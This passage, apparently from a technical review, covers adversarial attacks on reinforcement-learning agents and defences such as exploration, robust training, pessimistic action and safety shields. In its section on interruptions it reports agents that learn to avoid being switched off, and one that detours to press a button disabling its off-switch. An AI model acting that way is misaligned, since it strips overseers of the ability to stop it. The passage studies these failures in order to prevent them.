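The median needs some exploration to work. If the attacker corrupts the reward the first time a UCB agent pulls the best arm, that one reward is the median, and the agent never pulls the arm again. Guan and colleagues therefore schedule extra pulls of every arm, less often over time. They also show that for an ε-greedy agent that uses medians, the usual decaying exploration is enough. Both methods keep regret logarithmic as long as the share of attacked rounds stays below a threshold, so permanent exploration isn't necessary here.

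In the grid experiment, taking the median reward would help with the flipped goal rewards. At p = 0.3, the median of 15 recorded rewards from the same goal has the right sign 95% of the time.

### Recent bounds

Later work has reduced the damage that a given amount of falsification can do. According to *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026), the first regret bounds for agents that don't know C multiplied C by the difficulty of telling the arms apart, while later bounds added the two. With two arms, a gap of 0.1 and C = 100, the multiplicative bound is of order 2,000 and the additive bound of order 210, ignoring constants and logarithms. Both apply to an attacker who commits to a falsification before seeing the action. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) calls the additive form the standard benchmark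 and extends it to rewards with extreme random noise.

In the hardest case, an adversary changes the rewards every round, and the reported rewards can also be falsified after the agent acts. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) explains why algorithms such as Exp3 struggle with this. Exp3 divides each reward by the probability of choosing that action, so an attacker can wait until the agent takes a rare action and falsify only that reward. If the action had a probability of 0.0045, each false point of reward would shift the action's estimated reward by 222 points. Keeping some exploration helps here, because a floor of 0.05 on the probability would limit the shift to 20 points.

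Di and Gu's method limits this effect without a high floor. It estimates rewards with weights that don't grow in inverse proportion to an action's probability. In their setting, d features describe each action and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Apart from logarithmic factors, regret is at most of order √(dT ln K) + dC, and no algorithm can avoid the dC term. The agent has to know C in advance, and the method is too slow to be practical for infinite action sets.

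Models of attackers have also become more realistic. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025) studies an attacker who adds fake records instead of altering honest ones. The attacker can steer a UCB agent to its target with a total attack cost that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. It needs the fewest fake records if it gives each one the lowest possible rating, but it can use a more natural mix of ratings if it adds more records.

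### Rewards that are always false

Exploration can't correct a state's reward if every visit gives the same false reading. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies agents whose environment may contain such states, for example because of a faulty sensor. An agent that has explored everything will settle in the state with the highest recorded reward, even if that state's true reward is the lowest.

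Choosing at random among several good states can limit the damage. Suppose 100 states have observed rewards of at least 0.9, but one of them is really worth 0. If that false state has the highest observed reward, an agent that always picks the highest earns nothing, and an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 still picks the false state more than 90% of the time. An agent that picks uniformly among the 100 earns at least 0.89 on average.

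The paper's fuller solution lets the agent learn about a state's reward from other states, for example by asking a person in another room. If the reports from at most q states are false, and the agent can check a reward from more than 2q states, most of the reports about that reward must be right. The agent still has to explore to collect these reports, but it can stop once it has enough.

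## Does exploration noise protect against corrupted observations?

An attacker that corrupts observations has to act before the agent draws its action, so a random move can surprise the attacker. But the attacker influences which action looks best to the agent, and an ε-greedy agent takes that action most of the time.

### How a small change misleads a network

Agents that play video games usually estimate Q-values with a neural network, because there are too many possible screens to store values for each one in a table. A common design is the deep Q-network (DQN), which takes the last four frames of the game as input. In the standard version, these frames contain 28,224 brightness values between 0 and 1.

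Suppose the network's preference for "left" over "right" is a weighted sum of these values, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who knows the weights can darken each pixel that favours "left" and brighten each pixel that favours "right". Changing each pixel by 1/255, too little for a person to notice, lowers the preference for "left" by 1.1 because all the changes push the same way. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the preference by about 0.007.

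A real network behaves roughly like a weighted sum when the changes to its input are small. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) therefore calculates how the network's output responds to each pixel, then moves every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction is harmful. Stronger attacks take several smaller steps and recalculate after each one.

### What ε changes during an attack

If an attacker can make any action look best, an ε-greedy agent with K actions takes the attacker's choice with probability 1 − ε + ε/K. The table assumes four actions, only one of which is right.

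| ε | Agent takes the attacker's action | Agent takes the right action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.25% | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 92.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 12.5% |

One lucky move is enough to leave the trap in Åslund and colleagues' infected MDP, but many tasks need several right moves in a row. For example, if a paddle must move the right way five times in a row to reach a ball, an agent under constant attack succeeds about once in 100 million attempts at ε = 0.1 and once in 33,000 at ε = 0.5.

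Random moves during play therefore offer little direct protection. Exploration could still help indirectly, because it affects what the network learns during training.

### Two experiments with opposite results

*Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (Behzadan and Munir, December 2017) compared two ways of exploring under attack. Some DQN agents used ε-greedy exploration. The others used NoisyNet, which adds random noise to the network's weights and takes the action with the highest resulting Q-value. The network learns how much noise to add to each weight.

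NoisyNet rarely picks an action that looks much worse than the best one. Suppose the noise shifts each of two Q-values with a standard deviation of 0.1. The agent picks the worse action 24% of the time if the actions are worth 1.0 and 0.9, but only 0.02% of the time if they are worth 1.0 and 0.5. An ε-greedy agent would pick the worse action equally often in both cases.

The agents learned the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Once they were playing close to their best, an attacker who knew the network's weights began altering each observation with probability p. The attacker used FGSM to make the agent choose a different action, and changed each pixel by at most 0.004.

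The agents' scores fell and then recovered at p = 0.2 and p = 0.4, but didn't recover before the experiment ended at p = 0.8 and p = 1. Behzadan and Munir suggest that recovery began only when the agent's store of past experience contained enough altered observations to learn from. The ε-greedy agents' scores fell less, but the NoisyNet agents began to recover sooner.

They then attacked every observation of the trained agents. Agents that had trained under attack did better than those that hadn't, and ε-greedy agents did better than NoisyNet agents. Behzadan and Munir tentatively suggest that the ε-greedy agents took longer to start recovering, so they saw more altered observations and learned to handle a wider variety of them.

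Six months later, the same authors reported the opposite in *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise* (2018). NoisyNet agents withstood attacks better in all three games, both during and after training. In the game Assault, an attack during training hardly affected them.

| | December 2017 | June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Breakout, Pong | Enduro, Assault and one the authors call "Blackout" |
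| Attack during training | Attacker knows the weights and wants any wrong action | Attacker doesn't know the weights and wants a particular action |
| Attack after training | Attacker knows the weights | Both kinds of attacker |
| Agents attacked after training | Mostly trained under attack | Trained without attack |

These differences explain part of the conflict. An attacker who doesn't know the weights plans the attack on a copy of the network, and the authors suggest that weight noise makes such an attack less likely to work on the original. That advantage disappears when the attacker knows the weights. The 2017 explanation of why ε-greedy exploration worked can't apply to agents that never saw an attack during training.

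But NoisyNet also did better in 2018 against attackers who knew the weights, and neither explanation accounts for that result. It may be due to the choice of games, or to chance, since the 2018 experiment trained only two agents of each kind per game. The 2018 paper cites the earlier one but doesn't discuss the disagreement.

Both experiments compare ε-greedy exploration with weight noise. Neither tests an exploration floor, which would require comparing agents that keep a positive ε with agents whose ε has gone to zero.

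### Learning from attacked observations

In *Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) tried to explain why agents recover only when p is low. A DQN learns from random samples of its stored experience, and attacked observations bias its estimates. Behzadan and Hsu argue that this bias shrinks only if normal experiences outnumber attacked ones, so p must be below 0.5. They tested this on CartPole, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Agents again recovered when p was 0.2 or 0.4, but not when it was 0.8 or 1. These results fit a threshold of 0.5, but they also fit any other threshold between 0.4 and 0.8.

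They also proposed an exploration method that takes the attacker into account. Training usually exposes an agent to attacks in all states equally, although a wrong action does much more harm in some states than in others. *Adversarially guided exploration* instead weights each action by

e^((highest Q-value in the state − Q(s, a)) / T),

where T is a temperature that falls during training. The worst action gets the largest weight, so the agent practises the mistakes that an attacker would most like to cause. The next table shows how three methods would choose an exploratory action from three actions, with T = 0.5 for the last two methods.

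| Q-value of the action | Uniform pick, as in ε-greedy | Boltzmann | Adversarially guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 33% | 46% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 33% | 37% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 17% | 55% |

Behzadan and Hsu set T equal to the fading ε so that the method remains GLIE. Lowering T alone would make the agent choose the worst action every time it explored, so it also has to explore less and less often.

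To test guided exploration, they trained one attacker against a CartPole agent that had used it and another against an ordinary ε-greedy agent. The first attacker did less damage than the second and had to alter more observations to do it. However, its training hadn't settled after 100,000 steps, whereas the second's had settled after about 90,000, so it might have caught up with more training.

Guided exploration would be dangerous outside a simulator because the agent deliberately makes its worst mistakes. The exploration also fades, so any protection it gives comes from what the agent has learned. The method is therefore not a reason to keep random moves afterwards.

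### Why there may be no best policy

The three-state circle in which an agent either stays or moves on is an instance of a general model that Zhang and colleagues call the *state-adversarial MDP*. This model extends an ordinary MDP with a set of observations that the attacker may show the agent in each true state. The agent chooses its action based on the observation, while the reward and the next state depend on the true state.

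Once the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP. The attacker's actions are the observations it can show the agent, and its reward is the agent's loss. The attacker therefore has a best deterministic attack, which it can find by reinforcement learning.

The agent's problem is harder because the attacker responds to the policy. If the agent acts differently on two observations, the attacker can show it whichever one leads to the more harmful action. This is why, in the circle, choosing actions by coin flip does better under attack than the policy that is best when there is no attack.

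Zhang and colleagues also prove that there may be no policy, even a random one, that is best from every starting state. In the circle, an agent that always stays earns 100 from the second state. To earn that much under attack, an agent has to stay whatever it sees, because the attacker can show it any of the three states. But then it earns nothing from the first state, where the coin flip earns 50.

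The agent can still have a best policy on average if the designer knows where it will start, according to a 2023 result that Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, cite. In the circle:

- If the agent always starts in the first state, its best policy is to move on about 10% of the time, which earns 61.
- If it is equally likely to start in any state, its best policy is always to stay, which earns 67 on average.

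Moving on 10% of the time is the same as ε-greedy exploration with ε = 0.2 and "stay" as the greedy action. So an exploration floor can be exactly right for an agent that always starts in the first state, but the same agent needs no randomness if its starting point varies.

### Training the network to keep its action

Zhang and colleagues' limit on the loss under attack depends on how much the agent's action probabilities change between observations that the attacker can swap. The researchers therefore train the network to choose the same action for all of these observations. For a DQN, they look for the permitted observation that puts another action furthest ahead of the one the agent would choose without an attack, and add that lead to the quantity that training minimises. A lead of 0.2 adds a penalty of 0.2. The penalty stops falling once the original action stays ahead by a small fixed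 margin whatever the attacker shows.

They find the worst observation in two ways. The first is to search in small steps, as an attacker would, though this may miss it. The second is to calculate upper and lower limits on each Q-value across all permitted observations. If these limits show that the usual action always has the highest Q-value, no permitted attack can change it.

The table gives average scores without an attack and under a ten-step attack that could change each pixel by 1/255. The second row uses Behzadan and Munir's 2017 approach, with attacks on half of the training frames. Pong scores range from −21 to 21.

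| Training | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN | 21, then −21 | 34, then 0 | 1,308, then 56 |
| Attacks during training | 10, then −21 | 25, then 0 | 1,126, then 9 |
| Penalty, found by search | 21, then 21 | 34, then 24 | 1,245, then 1,006 |
| Penalty, calculated limits | 21, then 21 | 30, then 30 | 1,235, then 1,232 |

Zhang and colleagues report that training under attack raised the Pong score under attack from −21 to −5 in earlier work, but here it gave no protection against a stronger attack. This weakens the 2017 result, since agents may have learned to resist only the kind of attack they trained on.

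The penalty worked much better, and it protects an agent that acts greedily. In Pong and Freeway, the calculated limits guaranteed that no permitted attack could change any of the agent's actions. In a fourth game, RoadRunner, they guaranteed this for only 47.5% of actions, although the agent's score held up under the attacks that Zhang and colleagues tried.

These results are consistent with the proof that an agent may need randomness. In the circle, the attacker can make two states look identical even though the agent should stay in one and move on from the other. A change of 1/255 per pixel is usually too small to do this in an Atari game, so the network can learn to tell the screens apart and choose the right action for each.

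### Newer defences and harder tests

The penalty works less well on simulated robots. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) tested six defences, each against 2,328 trained attackers, whereas earlier work typically used between 30 and 200. They found that the attacker settings that did the most harm to one defence were often ineffective against another, so an agent can look robust only because nobody has tried the right attacker.

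Their own method, Advis, uses ordinary training episodes to estimate how the agent would do under attack. It gives each episode a weight that depends on how much an attacker could change the probability of the agent's actions. If an attacker could lower an action's probability from 50% to 40%, that step has a weight of 0.8, and ten such steps multiply to a weight of 0.11. The estimate therefore includes damage that builds up over many steps, while Zhang and colleagues' penalty applies to each state separately.

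| Simulated robot | Penalty: no attack, then worst attack | Advis: no attack, then worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,903, then 3,796 | 4,781, then 4,111 |
| Hopper | 3,555, then 1,129 | 2,600, then 1,569 |
| Walker2d | 6,129, then 401 | 4,627, then 2,155 |

Advis earns somewhat less reward when there is no attack, but does better in the worst case. On Walker2d, this advantage comes from how it performs against a few very effective attackers. When Andam and colleagues averaged over more than the most damaging 2% of attackers, the penalty did better than Advis.

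Another approach trains an attacker alongside the agent. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), the two take turns learning. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) points out that the attacker learns to beat a fixed version of the agent, which then changes. The attacker therefore has to keep learning too, which roughly doubles the computation. Andam and colleagues tested two versions of this training. Both had a lower worst-case reward than the penalty on HalfCheetah and Hopper, but on Walker2d one of them reached 1,624, compared with 401 for the penalty.

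*Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) trains a set of policies instead of searching for a single best one. For any two policies in the set, each outperforms the other against some attacker, and the agent adapts its choice among them to the attacker it faces. This is closer to the game theorists' advice to adapt to the opponent than to exploring with a fixed ε.

### Assuming the worst about the true state

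In Sun and Zheng's method, the agent keeps a list in memory of the states it could really be in. It removes those that the latest observation rules out and computes which states the others could lead to after its next action. It then chooses the action whose lowest Q-value over the remaining states is highest.

Suppose an observation fits two states. Going left is worth 8 in the first and −10 in the second, while going right is worth 5 in the first and 4 in the second. An agent that trusts the observation might go left, but a pessimistic agent compares the worst cases, −10 and 4, and goes right.

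The method uses this pessimism both when it learns Q-values and when it acts. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (November 2026), Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng tested which of these uses provides the protection. They created a variant, PB-GT, that collects training data under attack with the pessimistic rule but updates its Q-values in the ordinary way and then acts greedily. They also tested each set of learned Q-values with both the greedy and the pessimistic rule.

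In their main test, an agent crosses a 5×5 grid. Each step gives −1, a square with gold gives 10 and a square with a bomb gives −10. The attacker can make the agent's square look like a neighbouring one. An episode ends after 1,000 steps if the agent has reached neither the gold nor the bomb. The table gives averages over 500 training runs. The worst case is each run's lowest result across 22 conditions, made up of 21 trained attackers and no attack.

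| Q-values learned by | Rule for acting | No attack | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning | Greedy | 7 | −969 |
| Pessimistic Q-learning | Greedy | −15 | −976 |
| Pessimistic Q-learning | Pessimistic | −687 | −744 |
| PB-GT | Greedy | 7 | −950 |
| PB-GT | Pessimistic | −732 | −848 |

Most of the protection came from the rule for choosing actions. The pessimistic rule had a better worst case than the greedy rule in 89.6% of runs with pessimistically learned Q-values and in 76.4% of runs with PB-GT's Q-values. Training on attacked observations and then acting greedily was hardly better than standard Q-learning.

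However, the pessimistic rule did very badly without an attack. The agent usually couldn't narrow its position down to fewer than three or four squares, and because a bomb might be nearby, it was too cautious to reach the gold. About 70% of its episodes ran to the 1,000-step limit. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest acting pessimistically only when the agent is very unsure where it is or when its best two actions are nearly equal. An occasional random move might also get the agent out of a loop, but they didn't test this.

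The rule's drawbacks were much smaller in two other tasks. On a continuous version of the grid, the pessimistic agent earned 3.7 without an attack and 2.0 under an attack designed for its rule, compared with 4.1 and −20.8 for a standard agent. In CartPole, Venkatesh and colleagues took a standard network that had never trained under attack and changed only how it chose actions. This raised its score from 300 to the maximum of 500 against an attacker that tried 32 false observations at each step. The trained version of the pessimistic agent took about 34 times as long as a greedy agent to choose an action in that task, but still only about a millisecond.

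Every rule they tested at deployment was deterministic, which can be a weakness. Suppose the agent could be in either of two states, and going left is worth 10 in the first and 0 in the second, while going right is worth 0 in the first and 10 in the second. Either action alone guarantees only 0, but choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees an average of 5. A pessimistic agent that could choose probabilities as well as actions would choose the coin flip, just as Littman's minimax-Q finds a mixed strategy.

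### Adding noise to the observation

An agent can also add random noise to each observation and then take the action that looks best. This method is called *policy smoothing*, and *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) develops it further. The attacker's change becomes hard to distinguish from the noise, which allows a guarantee about the agent's score.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let τ be the square root of the sum of all the attacker's squared changes over an episode. If the agent reaches some score with probability p without an attack, it still reaches that score under attack with probability at least

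Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − τ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 95% and τ half as large as σ, the guarantee is 87%. An ε-greedy agent has no comparable protection, because a tiny change that reverses the order of two Q-values moves nearly all of its probability to the other action.

The guarantee is weak against attacks that change many pixels. Changing all 28,224 values in one DQN input by 1/255 gives τ = 0.66. To keep the 87% guarantee after just one such attack, the agent would need noise with a standard deviation of 1.3, which is more than the full range from black to white. The agent also has to play well on the noisy images, or p will be low even without an attack.

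### The missing test

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have attacked a trained agent's observations and compared random with deterministic action in that same agent. A researcher could do this by freezing one network, running it with several values of ε, and training new attackers against each version. Including an agent that chooses its action probabilities to suit the attack would show whether any benefit came from giving every action a minimum probability or from randomising where it helps.

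Small pixel changes would be a poor attack for this test, because a well-trained greedy agent can often resist them. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* uses an image generator to make larger changes that alter what the picture shows. In Pong, for example, such an attack might draw the ball in a different place. If a false screen looks just like a real one that requires a different action, no amount of training on single screens will teach the agent to distinguish them, so it would have to rely on memory or randomness.

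## What permanent randomness costs, and how to limit the damage

An agent with a constant ε loses a little reward per round on average. In some tasks, though, a few random moves do nearly all the harm. When driving, for example, a random turn may add only a minute to the journey, but on a mountain road it can cause a crash.

### Walking beside a cliff

The cliff walk, which Åslund and colleagues take from Sutton and Barto's textbook, shows how quickly small risks add up. An agent crosses a grid 12 squares wide and 4 high, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten squares between those corners are a cliff. Each move gives a reward of −1, except that stepping onto a cliff square gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start.

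The shortest route goes up one square, along the edge and down again, which takes 13 moves. On 11 of them, one of the four directions leads off the cliff. At ε = 0.1 the agent picks that direction 2.5% of the time, so it falls in about 24% of its attempts (1 − 0.975¹¹).

A route one row higher takes 15 moves. After the first move, the agent has to slip twice to fall, and it falls in only about 3% of attempts. As in the delivery example, Sarsa learns the safer route, while Q-learning learns the shortest one and keeps falling. An agent on the edge earns about −50 on average by the time it reaches the goal, compared with about −20 for an agent one row higher.

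Exploring also lowers reward by making the agent take the detour. The route along the edge becomes better only when ε drops below about 0.008, so a Sarsa agent whose ε never falls below 0.01 should take the longer route forever.

Leike and colleagues tested a similar task in which a robot crosses an island and breaks if it enters the water. The agent receives its distance from the water at every step. Rainbow and A2C both learned to reach the goal, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times during training because neither algorithm could treat the distance as a safety limit.

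### A drink that raises the exploration rate

In another of their environments, the agent can collect a gold coin worth 50, which ends the episode. On the way it can drink a flask of whisky worth 5, but the drink raises its ε to 0.9. Each step gives a reward of −1.

A drunk agent moves in the direction it intends 32.5% of the time and in each of the other three directions 22.5% of the time. In open space, it gets closer to the gold by an average of only a tenth of a square per step. If the gold is five squares away, the walk takes about 50 steps and loses far more reward than the whisky provides.

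Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow on this task with ε fixed at 0.2 before the drink. The agent drank the whisky when trained with Rainbow's usual Q-learning update, but learned to walk around the flask when trained with a Sarsa update. Q-learning values the drink as if the agent could walk straight to the gold afterwards, while Sarsa learns from the random moves the agent actually makes after drinking.

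The Q-learning agent also learned to avoid the whisky when each update included the rewards from its next three moves, because some of those moves were random.

### How an adversary can use random moves

Even a Sarsa agent can end up beside the cliff if an adversary blocks the safer route or makes it look blocked. Suppose the agent has four actions, one of which leads off the edge, and ε = 0.05. It has a 1.25% chance of falling at each step, so if the adversary makes it walk along 100 such squares, it has a 72% chance of falling. A greedy agent that sees the edge correctly would get past safely.

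The adversary can carry out this attack without predicting when the agent will slip, because beside a cliff only one random move has to go wrong. Random moves do protect the passenger in the ambush on the self-driving car, since that attacker needs the car to take the expected turn every time.

### Removing the worst actions

Åslund and colleagues note that the car's random moves shouldn't include driving off the road. In his thesis, Åslund calls an action unsafe if its reward is at or below a threshold the designer sets. An agent explores safely in the limit if its total probability of taking an unsafe action tends to zero in every state. An ε-greedy agent can meet this condition beside a cliff only if ε goes to zero.

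The thesis offers two alternatives. One, *restricted rank-based randomisation* (RRR), keeps rank-based exploration but sets the probability of the lowest ranks to zero. Åslund's example is a cliff walk with five actions, one of which is to stay put. If the cliff is a rectangle, at most one action from any square leads over the edge, so it is enough to set the probability of the lowest rank, the fifth, to zero.

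The other method, *RRR-mellowmax*, fixes the probability of the greedy action and divides the remaining probability among the other actions by the Boltzmann rule. A tuning parameter determines β. The table compares the methods on a square beside the cliff, using invented Q-values.

| Action | Q-value | ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | RRR, fifth rank removed | RRR-mellowmax, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 10 | 92% | 92% | 92% |
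| Up | 8 | 2% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Stay | 7 | 2% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Left | 6 | 2% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| Down (off the cliff) | −90 | 2% | 0% | 0.0002% |

All three agents take a non-greedy action 8% of the time. The ε-greedy agent falls in one of every 50 visits, and the RRR-mellowmax agent falls in about one of every 600,000.

RRR-mellowmax doesn't require the designer to count the unsafe actions, but β has to be large enough to make them rare. At β = 0.01, the agent in this example would fall on 0.9% of visits, almost half as often as the ε-greedy agent. The designer has to trade safety against unpredictability, because a small β also spreads the non-greedy moves more evenly, which makes the agent harder for an adversary to prepare for.

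Neither method prevents falls during training. The convergence proof requires the agent to try every action infinitely often, so even the removed rank is still chosen with a probability that shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to the square. If that probability starts at 20%, the agent falls about 40 times in its first 10,000 visits. With a constant probability of 2%, it would fall about 200 times.

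### Where the ranking goes wrong

RRR works only if the designer knows how many actions are unsafe. At a corner where two directions lead off the cliff, removing the fifth rank leaves one of those directions available. Removing two ranks everywhere would make the agent more predictable than it needs to be on squares where no action is dangerous. Åslund suggests using different probabilities in dangerous and safe places, but then the designer has to know which places are dangerous.

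The ranking also depends on what the agent perceives. If an attacker makes a square beside the cliff look like one where moving down leads to the goal, "down" becomes the greedy action and the agent walks off the edge. Åslund's guarantee holds only if the agent perceives its position correctly.

In the three-state trap, the agent has only two actions, so removing the lower-ranked one makes it greedy again and takes away the random move that could free it.

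Removing actions also makes the agent easier to prepare for. The attacker who could prepare for two actions was ready for the five-action ε-greedy agent 94% of the time. If RRR leaves only two alternatives to the greedy action, that rises to 96%.

### Obeying the stop button

An operator can limit the damage from a bad move by interrupting the agent, but frequent interruptions can prevent it from learning. If the operator always stops the agent in a particular state and the agent always obeys, it never learns the value of its other actions there. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) therefore lets the agent ignore some interruptions, with a probability that falls to zero.

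Their schedule, for the n-th visit to a state, is

- ε = c/√n
- probability of obeying an interruption = 1 − c′/√n

where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button on every visit, the agent tries a given action at random with probability

(c′/√n) × (c/√n) ÷ K = cc′/(Kn).

These probabilities have an infinite sum over repeated visits, so exploration never ends. If the probability of obeying rose faster, as 1 − c′/n, the sum would be finite and the agent might stop exploring too soon.

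Orseau and Armstrong left open whether obedience could rise faster without losing the convergence guarantees. An exploration floor is one way to do this. Åslund proves that if every action keeps a positive probability in the limit, the agent can obey with probability 1 − c′/n and still explore forever. The table uses c′ = 0.5 and assumes an interruption on every visit.

| Visits to the state | Obeys, fading exploration | Obeys, exploration floor |
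|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | 99.5% | 99.995% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.95% | 99.99995% |

Over a million interruptions, the agent with fading exploration ignores about 1,000, while the agent with an exploration floor ignores about 7. This advantage of permanent randomness doesn't depend on fooling an adversary. The agent loses it if RRR sets an action's probability to zero, because exploration of that action then fades again. RRR-mellowmax keeps the advantage because it never sets an action's probability to zero.

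The learning algorithm also matters. Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that earns a reward of 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. Half the time it rains, and a person has to switch the robot off and bring it inside. If the robot counts the interrupted trips, going outside averages 0.5, so it learns to stay indoors.

Q-learning avoids this bias, but Sarsa doesn't, because it learns from the forced actions as well as the random ones. Learning from the actions it actually takes keeps a Sarsa agent away from the cliff, but also leads it to avoid interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong's variant, Safe-Sarsa, draws the next action for its update from the agent's own policy, as if nobody had interrupted it, so it still accounts for the random moves but ignores the interruptions.

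Leike and colleagues observed this difference in a task where a button disables the off-switch. A2C, which learns on-policy, took a detour to press the button, while Rainbow with its usual Q-learning update did not.

### Blocking unsafe actions with a shield

A *shield* is a program that checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks the unsafe ones. It usually relies on a model of the environment rather than on learned Q-values, so it can protect the agent as soon as training starts.

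*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes shields that remove blocked actions and scale up the probabilities of the others. In the five-action example, a shield that blocks "down" raises the ε-greedy agent's probability of going right from 92% to 93.9% and gives each of the other three actions 2.04%. The agent explores as before elsewhere on the grid.

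A shield also makes the detour unnecessary. In the original cliff walk with ε = 0.1, an agent that can't step off the edge earns about −14 per trip on the shortest route, which runs along the edge, compared with −20 for an unshielded agent that walks one row higher. With the shield, Sarsa and Q-learning would both learn the shortest route.

### Limiting a risk that can't be removed

Often no action is completely safe. Wind can blow a robot sideways, for example. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead limit the chance that the agent ever reaches an unsafe state. Their shield first calculates the lowest possible risk from each state. It then gives the agent a risk budget, which the agent divides among the states it might reach next.

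Suppose the remaining risk budget is 5%. One action leads to a ledge half the time and to safe ground otherwise. If even the most careful agent on the ledge has an 8% risk of falling, the action carries an average risk of 4%, and the shield allows it. If the risk on the ledge is 12%, the average is 6%, which exceeds the budget. The agent may still take the action with probability up to 5/6 if it takes a risk-free action otherwise. The shield thus restricts the agent's probabilities without forcing it to be deterministic.

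The guarantee applies both during and after training. In one test, an agent had to get past lava with at most a 1% chance of reaching it, even though 4% of its moves went in the wrong direction. The shielded agent stayed within the limit and learned to collect nearly the full reward, but more slowly than an unshielded agent, which immediately took a direct but much riskier route. The method also worked in a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states.

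Heck and colleagues prove that a shield that tolerates some risk can't both guarantee safety and leave every safe policy alone. For example, suppose a robot enters one of two rooms with equal probability, each room has a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the limit on crashes is 50%. A robot that takes the shortcut in only one room crashes half the time, which is within the limit, but a robot that takes it in both always crashes. The shield can observe only the room the robot has entered, not what the robot would have done in the other. To guarantee safety, it has to block the shortcut in at least one room, even for a robot that would have used only that one.

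The widely used *δ-shields* judge each action separately. They allow an action if it doesn't raise the risk too much compared with the safest alternative. Heck and colleagues show that the small risks this allows can add up to more than the overall limit.

### When the model is uncertain

Building most shields requires knowing the probabilities that matter for safety. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) estimates them from earlier data or a simulator and allows for error. If a robot slipped in 10 of 1,000 trials, its estimated risk of slipping is 1%, but a 95% confidence interval reaches about 1.8%. The paper's shield is based on the worst probabilities in such a range. With high confidence, this keeps the true risk within the limit, and the shield becomes less restrictive as more data narrow the range. In the paper's experiments,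 shields based on the single best estimate sometimes broke the limit.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield and the policy together while the agent learns, but the designer must still know the states and which moves between them are possible. *ProSh* (2025) needs no model, but its guarantee depends on how accurately the agent has learned to estimate risk, and its theory covers only deterministic environments.

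### Shields and adversaries

A shield can account for an adversary if the model includes everything the adversary might do. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this in a grid where a pursuer tries to catch the agent. The shield assumes the pursuer always makes its most dangerous move. An agent trained without the shield never learned to escape reliably, and the number of times it was caught kept rising.

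Like RRR, a shield makes the agent more predictable. A designer could compensate by maximising the entropy of the agent's remaining choices. *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2018) gives a method for doing this while meeting a safety requirement with a chosen probability. It leaves the case of opponents who respond to the policy for future work.

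Corrupted perception is harder to handle, because a shield that misreads the state may block the wrong action. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) tests shields under adversarial perception errors. The table gives results for a shield that uses only the current observation. TaxiNet involves judging an aircraft's position on a runway.

| Task | Failed | Got stuck | Stayed safe |
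|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| Obstacle | 2% | 98% | 0% |
| Refuel | 0.5% | 94.5% | 5% |
| CartPole | 1.5% | 0% | 98.5% |

In three of the four tasks, the shield prevented most failures by leaving the agent stuck. A higher ε wouldn't free an agent whose shield blocks every useful move. Remembering past actions and observations helps because the agent can use them to rule out many of the states that fit its current observation. But even a cautious shield with this memory failed in just over a quarter of runs with adversarial perception.
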